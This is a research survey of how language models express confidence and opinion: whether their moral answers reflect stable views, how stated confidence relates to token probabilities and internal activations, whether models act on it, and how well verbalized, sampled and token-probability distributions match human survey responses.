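Suppose that a model opposes assisted suicide in 99 of 100 samples. It may have something like a stable view, with one underlying position producing its answers to many different questions about assisted suicide. Alternatively, training may have fixed one answer to this kind of prompt, much as it fixed "heads" as the answer when a model is asked to flip a coin. The answer could come from training in either case, so showing that it did doesn't settle which explanation is right. Changing the question could help, because a stable view should produce consistent answers across different questions, while an answer fixed to one kind of prompt may not carry over.

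Large models often answer consistently across paraphrases, languages and related questions, which is evidence of a position broader than a fixed reply. But the coin flips, the effect of the "Answer: C" example and the sensitivity to rewording are evidence that high agreement can arise without such a position. Agreement between models from different companies adds little evidence of one, since the companies may have trained them on similar preferences.

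Stability under reordering is particularly weak evidence that a model has settled moral views. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to argue about moral questions, with the model itself judging the arguments. After training, reversing the options changed its verdict on 6.6% of the ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, down from 14.3%. But when the researchers presented personal conflicts from each side in turn, the model still sided with the narrator in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training. A few arbitrary worked examples in the prompt are very unlikely to give a model settled moral views, yet they reduced the reordering flips further, to 4.3%, without any training. With those examples, the model sided with the narrator in 48.8% of cases.

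Negation is a harder test of consistency. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) puts 14 ethical dilemmas into four grammatical forms, some of them negated, and checks whether a model's decisions are logically equivalent across them. A model that opposes an action should answer "no" when asked whether to do it and "yes" when asked whether to refrain. A model that always answered "no" would fail this test, even though its answers would be the same across repeated samples.

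Researchers can also check whether a model's preferences form a ranking, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) does. A model that ranks honesty above loyalty and loyalty above obedience should rank honesty above obedience. If training had fixed an arbitrary answer to each pair separately, resampling would show perfect agreement, but about a quarter of all sets of three values would form a cycle, because two of the eight possible answer patterns are cycles. One set of three proves little, but ten values give 120 sets, and separate fixed answers would be unlikely to produce almost no cycles across them. A model that had learned one ranking by rote could also produce this result.

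Requests for random choices, such as coin flips, could serve as a control for moral questions. A researcher could put both to the same model in the same format, then compare the probabilities of the answers and the effects of rewording. If "oppose" is no more probable than "heads" and changes at least as easily when the question is reworded, its high probability is not evidence of a view. If the moral answer stays consistent across negated and related questions while the random choice changes with the format, a stable view is the better explanation, at least for that model and topic.

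## What a model reports when it states its confidence

A stated confidence is generated text, so it depends on the question, the answer, any reasoning and the wording of the request. Training can also give a model a habit of writing "95%", just as it can with answering "heads" when asked to flip a coin. *ConfTuner* (2025) has the model choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and calculates the probability of each choice by applying the softmax function to the numbers' raw scores.

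A model generates its stated confidence as text, so the number has token probabilities of its own. A model might write "95" with a probability of 55%, "90" with 30% and "85" with 15%, but the reader sees only one of these numbers. The probabilities apply to the number, not the answer, so a model can have a 99% probability of writing "60".

### A handful of favourite numbers

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) had Qwen3-32B label texts and state its confidence from 0 to 100. On SST-2, a sentiment dataset, the model used only eight values (60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98), and more than half of its ratings were exactly 95. Across four datasets, the five most common values made up 92% of the ratings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same pattern, and neither reasoning nor a scale from 0 to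 9 removed it.

With so few confidence values, a user who wants to discard doubtful labels has few thresholds to choose from. Discarding 23.6% of the SST-2 labels left the rest 97.9% accurate. To get above 98%, the user had to move to the next threshold and discard 39.7%.

Merdjanovska and colleagues fix this by weighting each possible digit by its token probability. If $x_1$ is the tens digit and $x_2$ the units digit, the score is

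$$\sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(x_1=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(x_2=d).$$

Suppose a model writes "95", with probabilities of 70% for 9 and 30% for 8 as the first digit, and 60% for 5 and 40% for 0 as the second. Weighting the possible digits by their probabilities gives a score of 87 + 3 = 90. On the four datasets, weighting raised the number of distinct scores from 8–12 to at least 630, and a user who wanted 98% accuracy on SST-2 had to discard only 28.1% of the labels. But the average AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and the ECE barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234. The finer scale makes it easier to choose a threshold, but it adds little information about which answers are right.

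The formula is also an approximation, because providers usually return second-digit probabilities only for the first digit the model wrote. If a model is evenly split between 89 and 90, the formula gives 94 when it writes "89" and 85 when it writes "90", although the true average is 89.5. The method cannot be used if a provider returns no token probabilities.

### Where the number comes from inside the model

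A language model computes internal values, called activations, for each token of a text and updates them layer by layer. A token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used this to find out when a model forms its confidence. Their main model, Gemma 3 (27B), was given a trivia question and its own answer, followed by a request to rate its confidence. The line break after the answer comes before the request, so the activations there cannot depend on the request. If changing those activations changes the rating, the model had already assessed the answer in some way before the request.

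Pushing the activations at the line break towards those of high-confidence answers raised the model's stated confidence, and pushing them the other way lowered it. The same change one token later had no effect. When the researchers copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, even though the second question and its answer stayed the same.

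Another experiment tested how the assessment reaches the rating. When Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention from the position that produces the rating to the question and answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control condition. Blocking its attention to the line break changed about 21%. This second effect appeared only with a short prompt, perhaps because with a longer one the information travelled through the hundred or more tokens in between. The researchers conclude that storing an assessment and retrieving it later is the main mechanism, but probably not the only one.

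The stored assessment is more than a copy of the token probabilities. Six measures of the answer's token probability together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Rounding alone therefore does not explain the weak item-by-item correlation between stated and token confidence.

It is less clear whether the assessment is about correctness. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for two directions in the activations of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One predicts how often the model answers a question correctly over 50 attempts, and the other predicts the confidence it states. In Qwen2.5-7B, readings along the accuracy direction correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80, even though the prompt never mentioned confidence. But the two directions were almost at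 right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

The relationship also depended on the prompt. The cosine similarity between directions separating high from low confidence and directions separating high from low accuracy was as high as +0.26 when the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, and as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated itself in the same response. These two extremes come from different layers, however.

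Stated confidence can be related to accuracy even when the directions for the two in a model's activations are at right angles. If $w_a$ and $w_c$ are the two directions and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the readings along them have covariance $w_a^\top \Sigma\, w_c$. This can be well above zero even when $w_a^\top w_c = 0$, because activations tend to vary together. In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 (27B) tended to state higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71.

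Smaller models can do much worse. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) found that the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 gave near-maximum confidence ratings to 97.7% of its trivia answers, and that these ratings had an AUROC of 0.554. Simple classifiers that read the model's activations reached AUROCs between 0.619 and 0.837 on the same questions. Cacioli calls this a readout failure because the model contains the information but its stated number does not convey it. But researchers need an answer key to train such classifiers, and the classifiers may pick up information that the model never uses.

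Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that inflate its confidence ratings. They took questions that two 3-billion-parameter models had answered wrongly and replaced the wrong answer in the conversation with the right one. They selected the cases in which this sharply reduced a confidently wrong model's preference for high numbers. In these cases, cutting fewer than 0.6% of the connections between the model's components removed 74% to 79% of this preference. Largely the same components were responsible on different question sets.

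In each of the selected cases, the model favoured its own wrong answer over the correct one. Its confidence apparently depended on how well an answer matched what it would have said anyway. Other cases went the opposite way, so this is not a general rule. But if it happens on a contested question, high confidence shows only that the answer is close to the one the model would have given.

### What reasoning adds

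Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested whether a model states better confidence after reasoning at length. They gave DeepSeek R1-32B, an open reasoning model, 270 questions from five datasets. Whenever it tried to stop reasoning before a set length, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. With no reasoning, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. Average confidence stayed at about 95% for right answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones.

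The table compares stated confidence with semantic entropy computed from ten short answers. Together, the ten answers used about 180 tokens on factual questions and 240 on maths questions.

| Method | Factual: accuracy | Factual: AUROC | Maths: accuracy | Maths: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 51% | 0.66 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Stated confidence, about 220 tokens | 53% | 0.84 | 56% | 0.73 |
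| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 47% | 0.89 | 25% | 0.86 |

The factual questions are the better test of stated confidence, because reasoning hardly changed the accuracy of the answers to those questions but greatly improved the confidence ratings.

Podolak and Verma argue that a model's stated confidence summarises the alternatives it has written down, and that it has no hidden confidence to report. As evidence, they gave only DeepSeek's reasoning to another model, GPT-4o-mini, and asked it to predict the final answer. After about 3,400 tokens, the spread of GPT-4o-mini's predictions identified DeepSeek's errors almost as well as DeepSeek's own ratings did, with an AUROC of 0.841 against 0.851.

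This conclusion is too strong. The test shows that the written reasoning alone is enough to produce an equally useful score, but it doesn't rule out that an internal assessment also contributes. The two scores correlated at only 0.57, and Kumaran and colleagues found a stored assessment in Magistral Small, another reasoning model. More plausibly, models form a rough assessment as they answer, and writing out alternatives improves it. The harm that Miao and Ungar found from solving and rating together may be specific to smaller models not trained in long reasoning.

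If stated confidence does draw on the alternatives a model has written out, it could have an advantage over token probability on contested questions. Reasoning tends to push the token probability of the final answer towards 100%, whatever arguments the model considered, but a rating written afterwards could still reflect the rejected arguments. Podolak and Verma tested only questions with known answers, so this advantage remains a guess.

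### Whether models act on their stated confidence

A person who says "70% sure" but bets as if certain gives us reason to doubt the 70%. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, applied this test to ten models. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer cost $\lambda$ points, and declining to answer scored zero. A model with confidence $c$ should answer only if $c - (1-c)\lambda \ge 0$, which means

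$$c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

The confidence threshold for answering is 50% when the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, 91% when it is ten points and 99% when it is a hundred. At 70% confidence, answering gains 0.4 points on average with the one-point penalty and loses 2.3 with the ten-point penalty.

The researchers varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 on three question sets, ranging from school arithmetic to the very hard expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The models almost never declined to answer at any penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

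The table shows results on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The scores are adjusted for the size of the penalty, and the last column shows what each model would have scored if it had applied the formula to its own stated confidence.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the formula | Actual score | Score using the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
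| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |

A model can fit the formula perfectly by always stating 100% confidence and always answering, even if it is often wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the most consistent decisions of the ten models but an ECE of 0.726, so many of those decisions were probably confident mistakes. GPT-5 nano's stated confidence was more useful, but the model lost points because its decisions were not consistent with that confidence.

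In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) reached the more favourable conclusion that models use their confidence in deciding whether to answer. They asked four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 (27B), 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then repeated the questions with an added option to decline. Confidence in the first round predicted which questions the models declined in the second far better than the other factors the researchers considered. For all four models, stated confidence helped predict which questions they declined even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. Gemma declined less often when the researchers changed its activations to raise its internal confidence, and more often when they lowered it.

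These results are compatible because a model can decline the questions it is least sure of and still fail to decline more of them when the penalty for mistakes rises. In the last part of the experiment, Kumaran and colleagues gave the models an explicit confidence threshold. The models did use their confidence to apply it, so their difficulty may be in working out a threshold from a penalty.

### Is there a confidence to measure?

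Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask whether any of these methods measures confidence. Philosophers call a degree of belief in a proposition a credence. On the view that Keeling and Street consider relevant, a credence is a real mental state that, together with a thinker's goals, explains what the thinker does. They argue that researchers who attribute confidence to a model usually mean it literally. They think models may plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. Even if models have credences, they argue, the usual methods may fail to track them.

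Keeling and Street object to stated confidence because the number comes from a random draw, so whether the model reports its credence correctly depends on chance. They object to repeated sampling because the user's settings affect how often the answers agree. They accept that sampling at temperature 1 from the full distribution avoids this distortion, but they see no positive reason to expect the resulting share of each answer to match the model's credence in it.

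Their objection to token probabilities is that these belong to words, while credences belong to propositions. Taking the probability of "Yes" as the credence ignores "sure" and "absolutely", which also affirm the claim. Adding up all the affirmative words leaves some probability on irrelevant ones such as "triangle". One can remove those by dividing:

$$\text{credence} = \frac{P(\text{affirmative words})}{P(\text{affirmative words}) + P(\text{negative words})}.$$

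But this also removes "probably" and "perhaps", which express a degree of belief. If a model assigns 50% to "Yes", 10% to "No" and 40% to "probably", the formula gives 83%, and there is no obvious way to include the "probably". Rewording the question without changing the proposition can also change the result.

The objection about random draws is the easiest to answer. Random sampling makes a single report noisy, but a noisy report can still be evidence. Keeling and Street themselves consider asking many times and looking at where the reports cluster. Digit weighting approximates the average of those reports without repeated sampling. It is harder to explain why the reports should be connected with a credence at all.

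The later experiments offer the best reply to that demand, though they were not presented as one. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found an internal state that raises or lowers the confidence a model states, and Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found that changing a model's internal confidence changes whether it answers. A state that affects both what a model reports and what it does has much of the explanatory role that Keeling and Street require of a credence.

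The reply is incomplete. The researchers changed Gemma's confidence using the difference between questions where it strongly preferred answering to declining and questions where it barely did, so they may also have changed its inclination to decline. A thinker with credences and goals should also become more cautious when mistakes have worse consequences, but the models that Wang and colleagues tested did not. All of the evidence comes from factual questions. A state that predicts whether an answer will count as correct would explain this evidence equally well, and it is unclear what such a state would track when there is no correct answer.

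### When models use words instead of numbers

Models often express confidence in words such as "likely". In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to turn 11 such expressions into numbers from 0 to 100 and compared the results with a summary of 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but tended to give the others higher values than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51 for models and 37 for people, who disagree widely with each other about this word.

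A reader can therefore underestimate the probability that a model's wording stands for. For example, if a model uses "unlikely" for a somewhat higher probability than people do, a patient who reads that side effects are unlikely will be too reassured.

Some models also use the words inconsistently. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a matching phrase, and separately asked it to turn the phrase back into a number. The average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 27.7 for Llama 3 (8B). Answering 50 every time would give an expected error of 25.

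Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"Very Likely" Means "Uncertain"?*, found much larger differences, but with a different measure. They assigned each phrase the value that best predicted whether GPT-4o's answers containing it were correct. On a set of science questions, the value for "almost certain" was 0.68, compared with 0.92 in human ratings, and the value for "very likely" was 0.36, compared with 0.85. The value for "likely" was zero, probably because there were few answers, so the exact values deserve little weight.

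A model can therefore interpret "very likely" much as people do and still use it for answers that are often wrong. A table of human ratings converts the model's phrases into roughly what a reader would understand by them, but doesn't show how often the model is right. Researchers can correct the table on factual questions, as Duan and colleagues did, but not on contested ones.

### What "70% confident" means on a contested question

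Researchers typically ask a model how confident it is in its answer, or how likely it is to answer correctly, but rarely specify what the stated number should measure. Podolak and Verma note that researchers do not agree on what the reply represents.

Suppose a model says a four-day week would be fairer to workers and adds "70% confident". The number could be the probability that the claim is true, the share of people who agree with it, or a forecast of how often the model would give the same answer. It could also express how much fairer the policy is, rather than how strongly the model believes the claim. Someone who is certain that the policy is fairer in most respects but not all might write 70%, and so might someone who is unsure whether it is fairer at all.

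Researchers can separate these meanings by changing the prompt. They can ask for an opinion share ("What percentage of British adults would agree?"), a forecast of the model's own behaviour ("If you answered this question 100 times, how often would you say yes?"), or a judgement of degree ("How strong is the case for this claim, from 0 to 100?"). For the related claim about output per worker, they could ask for the probability that a particular trial would find an increase, and eventually compare the forecast with the trial's result.

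The scale also needs careful definition. Petridis and colleagues had to define both ends of theirs because some models in early tests took higher numbers to mean less likely. Even with these definitions, when they asked gpt-oss-20b to explain its rating of "almost certain", it sometimes estimated how often the prompt's wording would occur in ordinary text. In one case it answered 1 out of 100.

Even when a prompt specifies exactly what to estimate, the model may not estimate it. Researchers can check by asking the same model about many claims, with separate questions about public opinion, its own future answers and the strength of the case for each claim. If it writes 70% almost every time, the number is probably a default response that measures none of these.

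## Comparisons on opinion surveys

Researchers can ask a model what percentage of Republicans would choose each answer to a survey question. They can also ask the model to answer as a Republican and estimate the same percentages from its token probabilities or samples. Comparing the stated, token-probability and sampled estimates with real survey results gives the most direct evidence of how much they differ on questions of opinion.

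### Three ways to express one distribution

Meister and colleagues used three sets of questions. The first was 100 questions from OpinionQA on which Americans often disagree, with the answers of Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and white people. The second was the 100 questions that divide countries most in GlobalOpinionQA, which combines two international surveys. For the third, they asked 346 people how likely they were to read each of 26 books, drawn from a list of 235.

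The researchers obtained the model's estimate of a group's answers in three ways. They had the model write a percentage for each option (a verbalized distribution), had it write a sequence of 30 letters as if 30 members of the group had answered in turn, or read the token probabilities of the option letters. They scored each estimate by its total variation distance from the group's real answers.

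This score heavily penalises certainty on divided questions. In one Pew survey, 54.8% of respondents thought that a person needs to believe in God to be moral, and 45.2% did not. A model that assigns 100% to the majority's answer is 0.452 away from this result, while an uninformed guess of 50% for each answer is 0.048 away.

Before using the surveys, Meister and colleagues tested the three methods on a biased coin. They told GPT-4 the probability of heads, so it didn't need to know anything about public opinion. The percentages it wrote and the proportions in its 30-flip sequences were close to the stated probability, but its token probabilities for a single flip were far off. The three methods can therefore give different results even when there is no disagreement among people. None of the survey comparisons below includes matched factual questions, so they don't measure how much such disagreement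 adds to the difference.

The probability of heads changed from one position in the sequences to the next, so GPT-4 was not making independent draws from a fixed distribution. It may have been adjusting later flips to balance earlier ones. A model can't do this in separate runs, because its earlier answers aren't in the context.

### Scores against real answers

The table shows the average distance from the survey results when the prompt named a group. Lower scores are better. A uniform guess, which gives every option the same share, scored 0.363. Anthropic did not provide token probabilities for its models.

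| Model | Verbalized distribution | Sequence of 30 answers | Token probabilities | Token probabilities, temperature adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |

Every verbalized distribution was more accurate than a uniform guess, while unadjusted token probabilities were always less accurate. Meister and colleagues call the difference between the sequence and verbalized scores the knowledge-to-simulation gap. The sequence error was 9% larger than the verbalized error for GPT-3.5 and 44% larger for Claude Opus.

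Some of that gap could be due to chance. Thirty random draws from the true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average. If this error combines with GPT-4's verbalized error as independent errors usually do, the total is $\sqrt{0.229^2 + 0.115^2} \approx 0.256$. Chance would then account for about half of GPT-4's gap, but only a little over a quarter of Claude Opus's.

The averages also hide large differences between the question sets and prompts, as the scores for GPT-4 show.

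| GPT-4's estimate | OpinionQA | GlobalOpinionQA | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess, for comparison | 0.381 | 0.486 | 0.223 |
| Verbalized, no group named | 0.400 | – | 0.230 |
| Verbalized, group named | 0.181 | 0.319 | 0.248 |
| Verbalized, group named, with its answers to five similar questions | 0.179 | 0.237 | 0.208 |
| Token probabilities, group named | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.682 |

When the prompt named no group, GPT-4's percentages were slightly worse than a uniform guess. Both the percentages and the uniform guess were the same for every group, so differences between the groups don't explain this result. There is therefore little reason to read a model's percentages as public opinion when the prompt doesn't say whose opinions to estimate.

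Naming the group in the prompt helped greatly on the political questions but made the verbalized distribution slightly worse on the book questions. Meister and colleagues suggest that steering a model is harder when a group's values are only indirectly relevant to the question. Naming a group also produced stereotypes. For example, averaged over the five models, simulated Democrats were "very unlikely" to read a given book 13% of the time, compared with 33% for real Democrats.

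Two other factors could also explain the weak results on books. The political surveys were public and could have been in the models' training data, while the book ratings were new. The ratings are also noisy, with only about 18 people per book in each group. Since 30 draws give an average error of 0.115 on this set, 18 would give about 0.15. Even a perfect prediction of the wider population's ratings would therefore have an error of about 0.15, not far below the 0.223 for a uniform guess.

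People who tried the same task of estimating what others think scored 0.250 on OpinionQA and the books combined, against 0.204 for GPT-4's verbalized distributions. Meister and colleagues consider the human score a weak standard, because people are known to misjudge the views of the opposing party.

### What temperature can repair

Token probabilities can be wrong because they favour the wrong answers or because they favour the right ones too strongly. Changing the temperature helps only with the second problem, since it doesn't change how the options rank by probability.

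Meister and colleagues looked for the temperature that brought the token probabilities closest to the human answers. This closed 86% of the gap between the token probabilities and the verbalized distribution for GPT-4, and 97% for GPT-3.5. Most of the token probabilities' disadvantage therefore came from being too concentrated. However, choosing the temperature required the survey results, and anyone who already has those doesn't need an estimate.

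The small improvement for Llama 3, from 0.495 to 0.469, is hard to interpret. A high enough temperature makes any distribution almost uniform, so the best temperature should score no worse than a uniform guess, which scores 0.363. Either the search missed the best temperature or some options had no recorded probability, so the result is weak evidence that Llama ranked the answers badly.

Without the survey results, a user can only try the temperatures the provider allows. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) tested this approach with Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4.1 on OpinionQA. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 reduced the average distance between the token distribution and the human answers from about 0.61 to 0.47, which is still worse than the distance for a uniform guess.

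Temperature made less difference in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (Pavlovic and Poesio, 2024), and the verbalized distribution did worst. Pavlovic and Poesio asked GPT-3.5 whether texts were offensive or abusive and compared its answers with the votes of human raters. They sampled ten answers for each of 101 texts from each of three datasets. The table gives the total variation distance from the votes.

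| Dataset | Texts on which all raters agreed | Verbalized | Sampled, temperature near 0 | Sampled, 0.8 | Sampled, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HS-Brexit | 69% | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| ConvAbuse | 86% | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| MD-Agreement | 42% | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Pavlovic and Poesio conclude that higher temperatures bring the answers closer to human opinion. The table supports this for MD-Agreement, where raters disagreed most. The effect is tiny on HS-Brexit, and the highest temperature scored worst on ConvAbuse. Token probabilities scored about the same as sampling at every temperature.

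The verbalized distributions lost mainly on texts on which all the raters agreed. Suppose a model writes 80/20 when raters are unanimous and 60/40 when they are evenly split. Its distances from the raters' distributions are 0.20 and 0.10. A model that always puts 100% on the most popular answer has distances of 0 and 0.50, so it has the better average when more than two-thirds of the texts are unanimous. This was the case in HS-Brexit and ConvAbuse. Meister and colleagues chose political questions because people disagree about them, and such disagreement favours a flatter distribution.

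Flatness can't be the whole explanation, because sampling also did better on MD-Agreement, where raters agreed on fewer than half of the texts. GPT-3.5 had the weakest verbalized distributions in Meister and colleagues' comparison, so the choice of model may have contributed. The human votes are also a rough standard, because most ConvAbuse texts had only two or three raters.

### Disagreement about the most popular answer

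Liu and colleagues tested whether models' verbalized and token distributions favour the same answer, which they can do even when their shapes differ. Using the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions, they asked Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.1 (70B) and OLMo 3.1 (32B) to answer as a typical respondent from each country, and separately to write the distribution of that country's answers. The verbalized and token distributions had different top answers on 37% of the questions.

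Both prompts concerned the same population, so on these questions at most one of the two distributions can be right about the population's most popular answer. Neither method was clearly more accurate. Liu and colleagues gave each top answer a score of 1 if it matched the country's most popular answer, and a lower score the further it was from that answer on the answer scale. The verbalized distributions scored between 0.765 and 0.809, and the token distributions between 0.748 and 0.813. Llama did better with token probabilities, while the other two models did better with verbalized distributions.

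The verbalized distributions did better overall because their shape was closer to that of human opinion. Liu and colleagues measured shape by normalized entropy, which is 0 when one answer has all the probability and 1 when all answers have equal shares. The figures in the table come from prompts that named no country, and the last column shows what each value would mean on a two-option question.

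| Distribution | Normalized entropy | Equivalent two-option split |
|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 0.766 | 78/22 |
| Verbalized, three models | 0.83 to 0.87 | 74/26 to 71/29 |
| Token probabilities, three models | 0.17 to 0.51 | 98/2 to 89/11 |

The verbalized distributions were too flat and the token distributions too concentrated, but the verbalized ones were much closer to the human spread. Their better overall match therefore does not show that they better identify which answer people prefer.

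### The Mongolia anomaly

A flat distribution can also match a population by accident. Liu and colleagues ranked the 66 countries by how closely each country's answers matched OLMo's verbalized distribution when the prompt named no country. The alignment score uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move along the answer scale to turn one distribution into the other, rescaled so that 1 is a perfect match. Mongolia came second, although OLMo's training data contained almost no Mongolian text.

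Mongolian answers to these questions are spread unusually evenly, so even a uniform distribution matches them well.

| | Mongolia | Myanmar | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo's verbalized distribution | 0.888 | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| Uniform distribution | 0.863 | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Difference | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.092 |

OLMo's scores for Mongolia and the United States are almost identical, but it beat the uniform distribution by nearly four times as much for the United States. Relative to that baseline, it did about as well for Mongolia as for Myanmar, which ranked near the bottom. The prompt named no country, so the model wrote the same percentages for all 66 comparisons, and its high score for Mongolia is no evidence that it knows what Mongolians think. Liu and colleagues do not rule out that OLMo's opinions are close to those of Mongolians, but the score alone can't distinguish this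 from the effect of answers being spread evenly across the options.

### Mixing the two distributions

Liu and colleagues wanted a distribution with the shape of the verbalized one and the top answer of the token one. They take a weighted average of the two,

$$D = w\,D_{\text{token}} + (1-w)\,D_{\text{verbalized}},$$

and choose the weight $w$ by minimising

$$\mathrm{TV}(D, D_{\text{verbalized}}) + \lambda \max\Bigl(0,\; \max_{k \neq t} D(k) - D(t)\Bigr).$$

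Here TV is the total variation distance and $t$ is the top answer of the token distribution. The left-hand term keeps the mixture close to the verbalized distribution. The other term is a penalty, scaled by $\lambda$, that applies whenever an answer other than $t$ ranks first.

In an example from their prompts, the model writes 40% for A, 35% for B, 15% for C and 10% for D, while its token probabilities are 21%, 65%, 10% and 4%. Mixing the two with a weight of $w = 0.2$ on the token probabilities gives about 36%, 41%, 14% and 9%, so B replaces A as the top answer. The mixture is only 0.06 away from the verbalized distribution.

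Suppose the verbalized distribution puts another answer ahead of $t$ by $g$, and the token distribution puts $t$ ahead of that answer by $h$. The mixture puts $t$ ahead when the token distribution's weight $w$ exceeds $g/(g+h)$. Token distributions are usually concentrated, so $h$ is large and a modest weight is enough. GPT-4.1 had a weight of 0.24 on OpinionQA, so a token distribution that puts all its probability on $t$ can overturn a verbalized lead of up to about 32 points.

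The researchers tested the mixture on the three question sets from Meister and colleagues with six models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The verbalized distribution had the same top answer as the token distribution 71.6% of the time, and mixing raised this to 95.6%. Mixing also raised the average distance from human answers from 0.288 to 0.338. Weights fitted on one question set worked well on the others.

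If the only aim is to estimate public opinion, the mixture is worse than the verbalized distribution. Its advantage depends on a combined score, which is the rate of agreement with the token distribution's top answer minus the distance from human answers. The token distribution's own agreement rate is 100% by definition. Weighting the two parts equally is also a choice, and someone studying public opinion may not care what answer the model would give.

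The mixture's average entropy was 0.73, close to the human figure of 0.75 on these questions, although it was not fitted to match entropy. Some improvement was likely, because the mixture combines a distribution that is too flat with one that is too concentrated. But the mixture was also close for individual models, differing from human entropy by 0.025 on average, compared with 0.095 for the verbalized distributions.

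When Liu and colleagues re-ranked the countries using the mixture, Mongolia fell from second to tenth for OLMo and by an average of 11.3 places across the six models. To check whether the new ranking was better, they compared each country's alignment score with how well the model answered questions about everyday life there. The correlation was higher for the mixture than for the verbalized distribution in 10 of 12 comparisons. This support is limited because all 12 comparisons used the same 11 countries, which did not include Mongolia.

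### Simulating people and describing them

Many researchers want simulated respondents rather than a table of percentages. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on economic games and a personality questionnaire. They produced a simulated distribution by prompting the model for many individual answers and counting them, and a verbalized distribution by asking it one question about the whole population.

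The table gives the Wasserstein distance from the human distribution, first for the simulated distribution and then for the verbalized one. Game choices run from 0 to 100 and questionnaire answers from 1 to 5. Centaur is a model trained on records of psychology experiments.

| Task | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Centaur (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First move in an economic game | 26.7 → 8.9 | 21.3 → 5.4 | 27.5 → 9.7 | 16.9 → 32.3 |
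| Questionnaire answer, from demographics | 0.73 → 0.36 | 0.75 → 0.41 | 0.79 → 0.40 | 0.43 → 0.78 |
| Personality score, from demographics | 4.96 → 1.25 | 4.38 → 2.13 | 4.92 → 2.71 | 3.23 → 5.24 |
| Age, from personality scores | 3.70 → 5.90 | 1.67 → 1.86 | 4.01 → 9.85 | 5.18 → 15.73 |

The general-purpose models mostly described the population better than they simulated it. One reason is that their simulated people were too similar. Among the leading models, the general-purpose ones reproduced only 53% to 70% of the human standard deviation. In the dictator game, where a player decides how much of a sum to give to someone else, all nine commercial models were 25.8 points from the human choices, probably because they all gave the same answer almost every time.

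Centaur, by contrast, did better when simulating than when verbalizing on all nine tasks for which the study compares the two methods. It reproduced 93% of the human standard deviation and ranked second for simulated distributions but last for verbalized ones. Huang, Xie and colleagues report that models trained on behavioural data generally do better when simulating, but their figures show this clearly only for Centaur. The other three such models did better when simulating on 13 of 27 task results and worse on 14. Training on individual choices can evidently make a model better at imitating a population than at describing it, but doesn't always.

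The advantage of verbalized distributions also depended on the task. For age, 11 of the 13 general-purpose models did better with simulated distributions. The respondents' median age was 22, which a model could easily misjudge without information about who takes online personality tests. Each simulated answer also started from a real person's personality scores, so the two methods used different information. Across 17 models, the correlation between average ranks for simulated and verbalized distributions was 0.51.

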